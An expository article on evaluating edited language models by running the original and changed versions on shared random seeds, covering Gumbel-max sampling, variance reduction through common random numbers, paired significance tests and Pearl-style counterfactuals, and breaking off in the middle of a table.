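# Comparing a model with its edited version on the same random seeds

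## How two models can be run on the same random numbers

A paired comparison on shared random seeds is a way to measure what a deliberate change did to a generative model. An evaluator runs the original and changed models on the same prompts with the same random numbers, then compares each pair of outputs. The method exists because language models and image generators produce their outputs partly by chance, so one model may give two different answers to the same question. When an edited model answers a prompt differently from the original, the cause may be the edit or chance, and the two outputs alone don't show which.

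*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an extreme case. An evaluator compares two models without knowing that they are identical copies. On some prompts one copy will be right and the other wrong, so the evaluator may need a great many answers to conclude that the two are equally accurate.

This kind of luck affects scores enough to matter in practice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task by calling tools) on a benchmark of software problems. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they picked. Variation this large could easily hide a two-point drop in accuracy caused by an edit.

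### The changes under study

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to a model whose effects someone wants to measure. The main kinds are these:

- Knowledge editing alters a small part of the model's weights to change a particular fact.
- Steering shifts the model's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone.
- Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, such as demonstrations of following instructions.
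- Unlearning, or concept removal, tries to delete a body of knowledge or, in an image generator, the ability to depict something.
- Compression makes the model cheaper to run, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision.

Researchers increasingly study these interventions together. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) applies editing, unlearning and compression to the same models. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares base models with versions changed by ten factual edits, by training on another model's reasoning, or by unlearning Harry Potter.

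A *side effect* is a change in behaviour that the intervention was not meant to cause. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) give the example in *RippleBench* of a model that loses its knowledge of virology and then does worse on questions about allergies. They tested eight unlearning methods on one Llama model. With every method, accuracy fell most on topics close to the deleted one and less on topics further away. An evaluator can measure these losses in average accuracy without pairing, but pairing lets them compare individual outputs before and after the edit.

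### From scores to a drawn token

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the *temperature*, which the user sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service agent with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which become probabilities of about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02 at temperature 1. Halving the temperature raises the first probability to 0.87, and doubling the temperature lowers it to 0.45. Some systems also discard the unlikely tokens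 at this point and rescale the rest.

The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model to compute the next set of logits. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the text.

With the same weights and text, and with numerical conditions controlled, the model computes the same probabilities every time. Only the draw from those probabilities is random. *Sampling noise* here means the random numbers that decide the draw.

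The random numbers a model uses come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that behaves like random draws. The same seed gives the same sequence, as long as the program draws the same quantity of numbers in the same order. A model rerun with the same prompt, settings and seed should therefore write the same text again. On real hardware the match is almost exact. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that more than 98% of tokens matched when a second party recomputed a model's output from the shared seed.

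The seed fixes the random numbers, but the token they select also depends on the model's probabilities and on the rule that turns numbers into tokens. An edited model has different probabilities on at least some prompts, so the same random numbers may select a different token.

### The Gumbel-max rule

The simplest such rule lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a single random number, and takes the token whose stretch of the line contains it. Most modern software for running language models uses another one, according to Karvonen and colleagues, because it is more efficient on graphics processors. This is *Gumbel-max sampling*:

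token = argmax over t of (log p_t + g_t)

The program gives every token t in the vocabulary its own random number g_t, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the largest sum. The random numbers have to follow the Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided, bell-like curve, so that each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. To generate each number, the program can draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and set g = −log(−log u), as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) explains.

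Huijben and colleagues explain why this works with a poster session at a conference, where on average eight students and two professors turn up per hour, independently of each other. The chance that the first visitor is a student is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8. The same reasoning applies to tokens. The quantity −log u behaves like a random waiting time. Dividing it by p_t makes likely tokens tend to arrive sooner, and the token with the shortest wait is also the one with the largest log p_t + g_t. The widely used program vLLM draws tokens in almost the same way. According to *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026), it draws one waiting-time number per token, divides the token's probability by it, and emits the token with the largest result.

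Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The Louvre is in the city of", and only three tokens are possible. The original model gives Paris 0.70, London 0.20 and Rome 0.10. After an edit meant to make the model place the museum in Rome, it gives Paris 0.25, London 0.15 and Rome 0.60. The numbers are invented, but Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) made this edit to GPT2-XL in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Let the noise values be 0.70 for Paris, −0.20 for London and 0.40 for Rome.

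| Token | Noise g | log p, original | Sum, original | log p, edited | Sum, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.70 | −0.36 | **0.34** | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| London | −0.20 | −1.61 | −1.81 | −1.90 | −2.10 |
| Rome | 0.40 | −2.30 | −1.90 | −0.51 | **−0.11** |

The original model draws Paris and the edited model draws Rome. The noise column is the same for both, so the switch comes entirely from the changed probabilities. The edit made Rome the more likely answer, but not a certain one. If the noise for Paris had been 2.25, its value when u is 0.90, the edited model's sum for Paris would have been 0.86, high enough for it to draw Paris too.

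On a prompt where the edit did not change the probabilities, both models might give three tokens the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. With shared noise, the sums are identical, so the models always draw the same token. With separate noise, they would draw different tokens nearly half the time, and an evaluator comparing the outputs would see differences that the edit did not cause.

To generate a whole text, a model repeats this draw at every position, with fresh noise values each time. Two models that share a seed get the same values at each position. Once they draw different tokens, they are continuing different texts. The noise still matches after that, but their probabilities differ because of both the edit and the words already written. Ravfogel and colleagues note that small differences in token choice accumulate quickly.

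Using the same random numbers for both models takes no extra computation. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that, in an efficient implementation, the evaluator just starts both models with the same random seed. The models must share a vocabulary so that each token has the same noise value in both, and a model and its edited version normally do. An evaluator who wants to restart a text from the middle also has to store a little more information. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) store the state of the random number generator at every token so that they can recreate the noise for that position later.

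### Prompt, noise and surroundings

"We compared the models on the same seeds" can describe quite different experiments, because an evaluator can hold three separate things fixed.

One source of randomness is the prompt. If two models answer different questions, one may score higher because its questions were easier, so it is common practice to give both the same questions. Statisticians call this pairing, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses "paired comparison" in that sense. From here on, a *paired comparison* also requires shared noise, and a comparison that uses the same prompts but separately drawn noise is called an *independent comparison*.

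The sampling noise can be held constant whether or not the prompt changes. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a method for rewriting student work to earn a different score, does the opposite of Wang's pairing. It changes the score requested in the prompt and reuses the noise corresponding to the original text.

Some randomness comes from outside the model's own draws. An agent may search the web, query a database or wait for a user to reply. As Hydari and Iqbal observe, a seed cannot keep a webpage from changing between two runs, so the evaluator needs snapshots or recorded tool results. When the intervention happens during training, chance also affects the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Some simulations control much of this randomness with one seed. In the economic simulation in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), runs with different interventions but identical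 seeds have the same initial conditions and random shocks, and partly overlapping learning paths.

### What sharing the noise changes

Sharing noise does not change how either model behaves on its own. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, yes and no. The original model outputs yes with probability 0.60, and the edited model with probability 0.70. Each model's probabilities, considered alone, form its *marginal distribution*. A *coupling* sets the probability of each pair of outputs without changing either marginal distribution. The table gives these probabilities under three couplings.

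| | Independent noise | Shared noise | Mirrored noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Original yes, edited no | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Original no, edited yes | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Both say no | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| *Original says yes, in total* | *0.60* | *0.60* | *0.60* |
| *Edited says yes, in total* | *0.70* | *0.70* | *0.70* |
| *The models disagree* | *0.46* | *0.10* | *0.70* |

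The first column multiplies the two models' probabilities, so 0.60 times 0.70 gives 0.42, and so on. The second follows from the Gumbel-max rule. The edit raised the probability of yes and lowered that of no, so if yes had the larger sum before the edit, it still does afterwards. No draw can therefore change from yes to no, which is an instance of a property called counterfactual stability. The models disagree only in the 10% of draws where the edit changes a no to a yes. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove the general result for two answers. When the models' probabilities of the better answer are p and a larger p′, the second model wins with probability p′ − p and never loses if the noise is shared. If the noise is independent, it wins with probability p′(1 − p) and loses with probability p(1 − p′). In both cases, the probability of winning minus the probability of losing is p′ − p.

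The third column shows that the coupling in the second column is not the only option. It uses the simpler rule with a single number u, where the original model outputs yes when u is below 0.60 and the edited model outputs yes when 1 − u is below 0.70. This is a perverse way to compare the models, but it is a valid coupling because each model still outputs yes with the correct probability. The same two models disagree on 10%, 46% or 70% of draws depending on the coupling, which is not part of either model.

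Ali measured the effect of shared noise in a real system, across the questions of a benchmark rather than across two models. Qwen2.5-7B answered 500 multiple-choice questions 100 times, and every question within a pass had the same seed. The answers in a pass tended to favour the same letter, and that letter differed between passes. The share of answers going to each letter varied 11.8 times as much from pass to pass as it did after Ali shuffled each question's answers among the passes. When every answer had its own seed, the ratio was 1.03. With shared seeds, each answer on its own still followed the model's distribution, and the number of correct answers per pass did not vary more than it would with independent draws.

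### Three views of what a pair shows

Researchers who agree on all of this arithmetic can still disagree about what a pair of outputs is evidence of.

On one view, pairing only saves samples. The evaluator wants to know the average difference between the two models, which is the same with shared or separate noise, and sharing the noise lets the evaluator estimate it from fewer outputs.

Another view is that each pair is a true counterfactual, meaning that the second output is what the changed model would have produced if it had been run in place of the original on that same occasion. Ravfogel and colleagues base their method on this view and treat unwanted differences between the two texts as signs of an intervention's side effects.

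The remaining view is that only the distributions of outputs matter, because the sampling rule determines which output of the original model is paired with which output of the edited one, and different rules can fit the same two models equally well. On this view, an evaluator should compare how often each model produces each kind of output.

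## The view that shared seeds only save samples

The least ambitious reading of a paired comparison treats the shared seed as a way to save computation. An evaluator wants to know how much an edit changed a model's accuracy or how often it refuses a request. Each of these is an average over all the outputs the model could have produced, and the effect of the edit is the difference between two such averages. Let X be the original model's score on a randomly drawn answer and Y the edited model's. Then

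E[X − Y] = E[X] − E[Y]

whether or not X and Y depend on each other. Since sharing the noise leaves both averages alone, it affects only how precisely a limited number of samples can estimate the difference.

This view needs very few assumptions. People who hold it don't have to say what the edited model "would have" written on some occasion, or defend one sampling rule over another. If the two programs lose synchronisation and their noise stops matching, the estimate becomes less precise but stays centred on the right value, provided each model still draws properly random numbers. However, each output must be scored separately. A win-rate, for which a judge compares two outputs with each other, can change with the coupling.

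### Common random numbers

People who build simulations have used this technique, which they call *common random numbers*, since the 1950s. *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations* (Kahn and Marshall, 1953) puts "correlation of samples" first among three ideas for getting more accuracy from the same amount of computing.

*Monte Carlo* (1957), by Herman Kahn and Irwin Mann of the RAND Corporation, explains the idea with a dice game at a casino. A customer who throws a 3 on the first throw loses, while a customer who throws a 4 keeps throwing until either another 4 (a win) or a 7 (a loss) comes up. The owner is thinking of swapping the roles of 3 and 4 and wants to know how this would change his revenue. If he played many games under the old rules and many others under the new ones, he would have to find a small difference by subtracting two large, fluctuating numbers.

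Kahn and Mann advise playing one set of games and scoring each under both sets of rules. Unless the first throw is a 3 or a 4, the result is the same under both, so the owner records a difference of zero. If it is a 3, he keeps throwing until a 3 or a 7 appears. If a 3 comes first, the customer wins a dollar under the new rules instead of losing one, which costs the house two dollars, while a 7 loses under both sets of rules. Only 5 of the 36 possible first throws are a 3 or a 4, so luck in the other 31 does not affect the comparison.

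Kahn and Mann recommended the same approach for comparing bombing strategies and engineering designs. They remarked that an analyst might not believe the absolute results of two rough simulations but still believe the difference between them. Similarly, Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a benchmark score usually means little except in relation to other models' scores.

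### The variance of a difference

The saving comes from a short piece of algebra. The variance of X − Y is the average squared distance of X − Y from its own mean:

Var(X − Y) = E[((X − E[X]) − (Y − E[Y]))²]

Multiplying out the square gives

Var(X − Y) = E[(X − E[X])²] + E[(Y − E[Y])²] − 2 E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])]

and these terms are, by definition,

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The evaluator can't change the two variances without changing how the models answer. The covariance depends on the coupling. If the models tend to score above their own averages on the same draws, the covariance is positive and the difference varies less. Independent noise makes the covariance zero. If one model tends to do well on the draws where the other does badly, the covariance is negative and the comparison is less precise than one with separate seeds.

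Averaging X − Y over n independent pairs gives a standard error of √(Var(X − Y)/n), so the number of pairs an evaluator needs for a given standard error is proportional to Var(X − Y).

Suppose the original model answers a question correctly with probability 0.80 and the edited model with probability 0.82. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the original model's score X has variance 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 and the edited model's score Y has variance 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.1476. The evaluator wants to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.005, which would put the true difference of 0.02 four standard errors from zero.

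| | Independent noise | Shared noise | Mirrored noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.656 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Only the original right | 0.144 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Only the edited model right | 0.164 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Both wrong | 0.036 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0.144 | −0.036 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.3076 | 0.0196 | 0.3796 |
| Pairs needed | 12,304 | 784 | 15,184 |

The shared-noise column assumes a sampling rule with counterfactual stability, such as Gumbel-max, so no draw goes from right to wrong. The covariance is the chance that both models are right minus the product of their separate chances of being right, 0.80 − 0.656 = 0.144. The variance therefore falls to 0.3076 − 2 × 0.144 = 0.0196, and the evaluator needs 784 pairs instead of about 12,300, or 94% fewer.

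### When the covariance is positive

Using the same random numbers does not always help. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, describe experiments on a typical inventory simulation in which common random numbers made the results of competing policies negatively correlated, so independent runs would have given a more precise comparison.

*Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (Glasserman and Yao, 1992) examines when the method does help. Glasserman and Yao stress two properties, monotonicity and continuity. Monotonicity means that both systems should respond in the same direction to a change in a random input. In two single-server queues, for example, a longer service time can only delay departures, so a run of long service times delays both queues and affects the difference between them less than it affects either queue alone. Continuity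 means that systems with similar inputs should have similar outputs. They prove that, under this condition, the variance of the difference shrinks to zero as one system approaches the other.

Continuity is the more useful property for edited models. Tokens have no natural order from "lower" to "higher", but a small edit changes their probabilities only slightly, and for almost any noise values a small enough change leaves the selected token the same. Problems begin when a token changes. Glasserman and Yao advise simulators to look at "what happens when events change order", because that is where two runs stop responding alike. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports that in epidemic simulations the covariance from a shared seed tends to be small in practice, because the runs lose most of their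 correlation after their first difference. Long generated texts could lose correlation in much the same way after the first changed word.

Glasserman and Yao also call the phrase "common random numbers" both too broad and too narrow, a criticism that suits the sample-saving view particularly well. It is too broad because a simulator can produce any coupling, including a harmful one, from a single shared random number. It is too narrow because precision depends only on the joint distribution of the outputs, so a method that produces the same joint distribution without reusing any seed is just as good. If precision is the whole purpose, the evaluator should use whichever coupling gives the largest covariance, and sharing seeds is merely a convenient choice.

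Ng and Jordan extended the idea from two systems to many in *PEGASUS* (2000). Their method searches for a good *policy*, a rule that tells an agent which action to take in each situation. It tests every candidate policy on the same fixed set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and all the random numbers that the simulation will use from there. This leaves each policy's true value unchanged, but the estimated value is no longer random, so a computer can search for the best policy with ordinary optimisation methods.

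Someone who tries hundreds of edits on the same ten seeds and keeps the best may have found the edit that happens to suit those seeds, a risk that doesn't arise when comparing two models chosen beforehand. For an agent with two possible actions, Ng and Jordan show how many scenarios are needed for the estimates of all the policies to probably be close to their true values at the same time. The number grows only polynomially with the complexity of the class of policies, the accuracy required and the effective length of the simulation, and doesn't depend on how many states the simulated world has. They add that the way a simulator turns random numbers into outcomes can affect how well the method works, and that simpler ways are generally better.

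### Shared noise on language benchmarks

Corvelo Benz and colleagues applied the method to comparing language models. They use a causal model in which the choice of language model is one of several variables. The prompt, the language model and the noise values together determine the whole text and its benchmark score. To compare two language models, they change only that variable and keep the prompt and noise values the same. They prove three results about how sharing the noise affects precision.

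Their Proposition 1 is the variance formula in this setting. It states that the variance is larger under independent noise than under shared noise by twice the covariance of the scores under shared noise. The formula is safest to apply to one prompt at a time. Across a whole benchmark, two models' scores also rise and fall together because some questions are hard for both, and testing both models on the same questions already reduces the variance for that reason, even with separate noise. In an example with no sampling noise, Miller calculates that using the same questions cuts the variance by a third if the models' chances of success on each question have a correlation of 0.5. Shared seeds reduce the variance further only through the covariance within each prompt.

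Proposition 2 covers questions with two possible one-token answers, such as true and false. If both models give each answer some probability and the sampling rule has counterfactual stability, shared noise always gives a smaller variance. The worked example above is one such case.

Proposition 3 allows any number of one-token answers, one of which is right, and assumes Gumbel-max sampling. Under these conditions, shared noise reduces the variance if the second model is close enough to the first. The proof uses continuity. Two identical models always give the same answer under shared noise, and the advantage can't vanish the moment their probabilities start to differ. The proof doesn't show how close the models must be, so an evaluator can't use it to check whether a particular edit is small enough.

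A direct calculation says more. Under Gumbel-max sampling with shared noise, the chance that both models pick token t is

P(both pick t) = 1 / Σ_j max(p_j / p_t, q_j / q_t)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities and the sum runs over all tokens, including t. Suppose again that the models are right with probabilities 0.80 and 0.82, but that the original model's wrong answers are all B and the edited model's are all C. The chance that both are right is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.22), or about 0.68, compared with 0.80 in the two-answer case. The variance is 0.259, and the evaluator needs about 10,300 pairs. The accuracies are the same as before, yet the saving has dropped from 94% to 16%, because the edit changed which mistakes the model makes.

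The covariance in this example is still positive. For one-token answers it always is, however different the models are, unless one of them is certain to be right. If p and q now stand for the two models' chances of being right, the chance that both are right is at least pq/(p + q − pq), because the maximum of two positive numbers is never larger than their sum. This bound is more than pq unless p or q is 1. On such questions, the closeness of the models therefore affects how many samples shared noise saves, but shared noise never increases the number needed.

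There is no such guarantee for longer answers, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Corvelo Benz and colleagues used six Llama models. Three had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the other three were compressed versions of the largest, two storing weights in 4 bits and one in 8. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, with a single letter. They also answered 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K with just a number, and wrote programs for the 164 problems in HumanEval. Each model answered every question with ten different seeds.

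For the 1B and 3B models on MMLU's college computer science questions, they treated the difference over 1,000 samples as the true difference and checked how far the results from smaller subsets were from it. With shared noise, the error reached about 0.034 with 40% fewer samples than with independent noise. For more similar pairs of models, the reduction was as high as 75%, which corresponds to a variance a quarter as large.

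On GSM8K and HumanEval, shared seeds also reduced the number of samples needed to compare similar pairs, such as the 8B model and its 8-bit version. For other pairs, the scores had no positive correlation under shared seeds, so the evaluator would have needed as many samples as with separate seeds. This would be expected if two texts that diverge early soon become unrelated.

Results for Qwen models were more modest. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared eight of them, including compressed and distilled versions, and counted the pairs for which shared noise saved at least 10% of the samples. About 40% of pairs did so on college computer science, 61% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. An evaluator who picks two models from the same family may well save almost no samples. Comparing a model with its lightly edited copy is likely to save more, but 75% is the top of the range even for those comparisons.

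Shared noise also can't remove the variation that comes from the questions themselves. Write δ for the true difference between the models on one prompt. When each prompt gets one pair of answers, the total variance is

Var(X − Y) = Var(δ) + average of [Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)]

where the terms in brackets refer to a single prompt. Suppose the original model is right with probability 0.80 on every question, and the edit raises this to 0.92 on half of them and lowers it to 0.72 on the rest. The average gain is 0.02, as before, and with independent noise the variance is still 0.3076. With stable shared noise it is 0.0996, about five times as large as when the edit had the same small effect everywhere. The evaluator now needs about 4,000 pairs, each on a different prompt. An edit with side effects in both directions is harder to measure on average than a uniform one, even with perfectly shared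 noise.

### Analysing paired right-or-wrong answers

To benefit from any of this, the evaluator has to keep the pairs together in the analysis. Suppose two models answer 1,000 different prompts once each, with shared noise:

| | Edited model right | Edited model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 770 | 40 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 170 |

The original model's accuracy is 81% and the edited model's is 79%. If the evaluator reports only these two figures and their error bars, a reader would calculate the standard error of the difference as √((0.81 × 0.19 + 0.79 × 0.21)/1,000), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the change would then run from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.5, so the edit may not have changed accuracy.

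The standard method for paired data of this kind is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the *discordant pairs*, those in which one model is right and the other wrong. If the edit has no effect on accuracy, a discordant pair should be equally likely to go either way. Here 40 went against the edited model and 20 in its favour. With b and c for these two counts, the test statistic is

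(b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 60 = 6.67

A value this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The 940 pairs in which the models agree do not affect the statistic.

A test like this indicates whether accuracy changed but not by how much, so the evaluator should also report an interval. The variance of the paired difference is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)², which is 0.06 − 0.0004 = 0.0596. The standard error is √(0.0596/1,000), or 0.77 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a loss of 0.5, which excludes zero, although the same answers looked inconclusive in the earlier analysis.

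When there are few discordant pairs, the evaluator should replace the formula with exact coin-toss probabilities. Five discordant pairs that all go the same way have a two-sided probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%, and six have a probability of 3%. Shared noise makes small counts more common because it removes discordant pairs that are due to chance. In the two-answer example above, 784 pairs would include only about 16 discordant pairs.

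Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if the evaluator runs several seeds on every prompt. Suppose the 1,000 pairs came from 100 prompts with ten seeds each. The 40 losses might be spread over 40 prompts and the 20 gains over 20 others, or the edited model might have lost on all ten seeds of four prompts and won on all ten seeds of two. The table of counts would be the same in both cases, but in the second the evaluator has seen only four prompts get worse and two get better, which is quite likely to happen by luck.

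The remedy is to average the differences within each prompt and then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. When the losses and gains are thinly spread, this gives 0.75 percentage points, about the same as before. When they are concentrated in six prompts, it gives 2.4 points, and the interval runs from a loss of 6.8 to a gain of 2.8. Miller gives a general formula for groups of unequal size:

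SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c Σ_i Σ_j (d_ic − d̄)(d_jc − d̄) )

Here d_ic is the difference in scores for pair i in group c, and d̄ is the average difference over all n pairs. A group can be one prompt with several seeds, or several questions about the same passage. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error of a single model's score.

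Many published error bars probably ignore such things. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. For questions with several paraphrases, it resamples whole questions, which serves the same purpose as averaging within prompts. The software package *evalci* (2026) handles results paired by question and grouped by repeated answers, using statistical routines that are, by its own description, decades old.

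With a fixed budget, adding prompts is usually better than adding seeds. More seeds reduce only the sampling part of the variance, which shared noise has already made smaller. New prompts also reduce the part due to variation in δ.

### When sampling is unnecessary

Some evaluations do not need seeds. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, its chance of being right is the probability it computes for the correct letter. In the worked example, the evaluator could read 0.80 from one model and 0.82 from the other and subtract. This takes one pass through each model instead of 784 pairs of samples, and the result has no sampling error.

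Miller recommends scoring each question by the model's probability of answering correctly whenever the probabilities are available and the model answers without first reasoning in writing. If those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, this cuts the variance of the model's score by two thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per question. Sampling more answers per question approaches the same reduction slowly. Two answers cut the variance by a third, and six cut it by five ninths.

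Propositions 2 and 3 support shared noise mathematically, but both concern one-token answers, where anyone who can run the models can usually look up the probabilities instead of sampling. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge this for the two-answer case and say their aim there is to show that shared noise provably helps under some conditions. For long answers, an evaluator has to sample because there are too many possible texts to add up their probabilities. The support there comes from experiments such as those on HumanEval, where the savings depended heavily on the pair of models.

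Setting the temperature to zero also removes sampling noise, since the model then always picks its most likely token, but it changes what is measured. If an edit raises the chance of a right answer from 0.80 to 0.82, both models are right every time at temperature zero, so the score doesn't change. If an edit lowers the chance from 0.51 to 0.49, the score on that question drops from 1 to 0. Miller shows that setting the temperature to zero can also make a score less precise. In a true-or-false test with evenly spread difficulty, it triples the part of the variance that comes from the choice of questions, which resampling the answers cannot reduce. He advises against changing the temperature unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the new setting.

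An evaluator can also combine exact probabilities with sampling. Kahn and Mann observe that, when estimating the chance of throwing a total of three with two dice, there is no point in tossing the second die. After a one or a two on the first, the chance of success is exactly 1/6, and after anything else it is zero. Recording that chance halves the number of tosses and makes the estimate less variable. The same method applies to a model that reasons at length before choosing a letter. The evaluator can sample the reasoning with shared noise, stop just before the answer, and record the probability of the correct letter.

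## The view that each pair is a counterfactual

Evaluators sometimes want to know how an edit affected one particular output, which can't be determined from an average. Suppose a company finds in its logs that its model complied with a dangerous request. The company edits the model and asks whether the edited version would have complied on that occasion. The original model complies with this request 2% of the time and the edited one 1% of the time. The edit therefore halves the rate of compliance, but the two rates don't show whether it would have prevented the failure in the logs.

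Running the edited model again with fresh noise doesn't show whether the edit would have prevented a logged failure, and it makes the edit look better than it is. The edited model will refuse 99 times out of 100, but the original would refuse 98 times out of 100 if the company ran it again, because the logged failure came from an unlucky draw that fresh noise replaces. If the company instead reuses the noise from each logged failure, and the decision is treated as a single Gumbel-max draw between complying and refusing, the edited model would comply again in half of those cases. This matches the real improvement, a fall in the compliance rate from 2% to 1%.

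On the counterfactual view, this second output answers the company's question. This claim is much stronger than the sample-saving view requires, because it treats a single pair as evidence about a single event.

### Pearl's three levels

The claim comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which sorts causal questions into three levels. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates them with the medical questions below. The right-hand column gives similar questions about the edit that moves the Louvre to Rome.

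| Level | Medical question | Question about an edited language model |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom tell us about the disease? | Do texts that mention the Louvre usually mention Paris? |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? | How often does the edited model place the Louvre in Rome? |
| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | This text places the Louvre in Paris. What would the edited model have written instead? |

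Information from a lower level generally can't answer a question at a higher one. A drug trial might find that headaches go away in 60% of patients with aspirin and 40% without it. The trial would give these figures if aspirin helped 20% of patients and harmed nobody, or if it helped 60% and prevented the other 40% from recovering. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), each higher level requires stronger assumptions or data, and a counterfactual requires a fully specified causal model, including assumptions about the underlying mechanisms.

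*Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) recounts the philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection that the top two levels are not distinct, because the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. Pearl replied that the levels still differ strongly in a technical sense. They differ at least in practice for someone evaluating an edited model, who can use fresh runs to estimate how often it mentions Rome but can't identify the counterpart of a given text that way, however many runs they do.

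Ravfogel and colleagues complain that researchers who study language models use the word "counterfactual" loosely. Many of these researchers change a model and then generate its most likely continuation. This is an intervention rather than a counterfactual, because the new text doesn't depend on the text the original model happened to generate.

### A language model as a structural causal model

The causal model that Pearl's top level requires is a *structural causal model*. It consists of some variables to be explained, an independent source of noise for each, and a function that computes each variable from its direct causes and its noise:

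X_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i)

PA_i stands for the direct causes ("parents") of X_i, and U_i for its noise. All the randomness is in the U's, so once their values are fixed, the functions determine everything else.

A language model with Gumbel-max sampling fits this form easily. Let x be the prompt, θ the weights, w_<t the text before position t, and ℓ_θ(v) the logit for token v at temperature 1. The token at position t is then

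w_t = argmax over v of [ℓ_θ(v; x, w_<t) + U_t(v)]

Ravfogel and colleagues had to extend the standard definition slightly because a text can be of any length, so the model has infinitely many variables. Each token depends only on earlier ones, so each combination of prompt, weights and noise values still produces exactly one text.

An intervention replaces one part of this system and leaves the rest unchanged. Editing the weights changes θ to θ′, and changing the prompt replaces x. Neither affects the noise, which comes from a separate generator.

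Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps: inferring the noise from what happened (abduction), making the change (action), and running the changed system on that noise (prediction). If an evaluator has recorded the noise, abduction is unnecessary and the result is a single text. Otherwise, many noise values may fit what happened, and the result is a probability distribution over texts.

### Counterfactual stability

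Other sampling rules also fit this form, and some give odd counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with the rule that lays probabilities end to end along a line. Four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and the second one occurs, so the random number was between 0.25 and 0.50. An intervention changes the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. The same random number now selects the third outcome. The intervention left the second outcome's probability unchanged and made the third less likely, so it's hard to see why it should have changed the result from the second to the third.

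They propose a condition to rule this out. Let p be the probabilities before the intervention and p′ the probabilities after it, and suppose outcome i occurred. A model has *counterfactual stability* if, for every other outcome j,

p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j implies that the counterfactual outcome is not j

An outcome can only change to one whose probability rose by a larger factor, or fell by a smaller one. In the example, the second outcome's probability stays the same and the third's falls to about 0.83 of its original value, so the switch from the second to the third breaks this condition. When there are only two outcomes, stability reduces to an older assumption called monotonicity, under which a treatment that helps on average never harms anyone.

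Gumbel-max sampling has this property, and the proof is short. If the original model drew token i, then

log p_i + g_i > log p_j + g_j

For the edited model to draw j instead, it must be true that

log p′_i + g_i < log p′_j + g_j

The noise values are the same in both lines, so subtracting the first from the second cancels them and leaves log(p′_i / p_i) < log(p′_j / p_j). This means the edit multiplied j's probability by a larger factor than i's.

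In the Louvre example, the edit multiplies the probability of Paris by 0.36, of London by 0.75 and of Rome by 6. The table gives the edited model's draw for each possible draw by the original.

| Original model drew | Edited model draws Paris | Edited model draws London | Edited model draws Rome |
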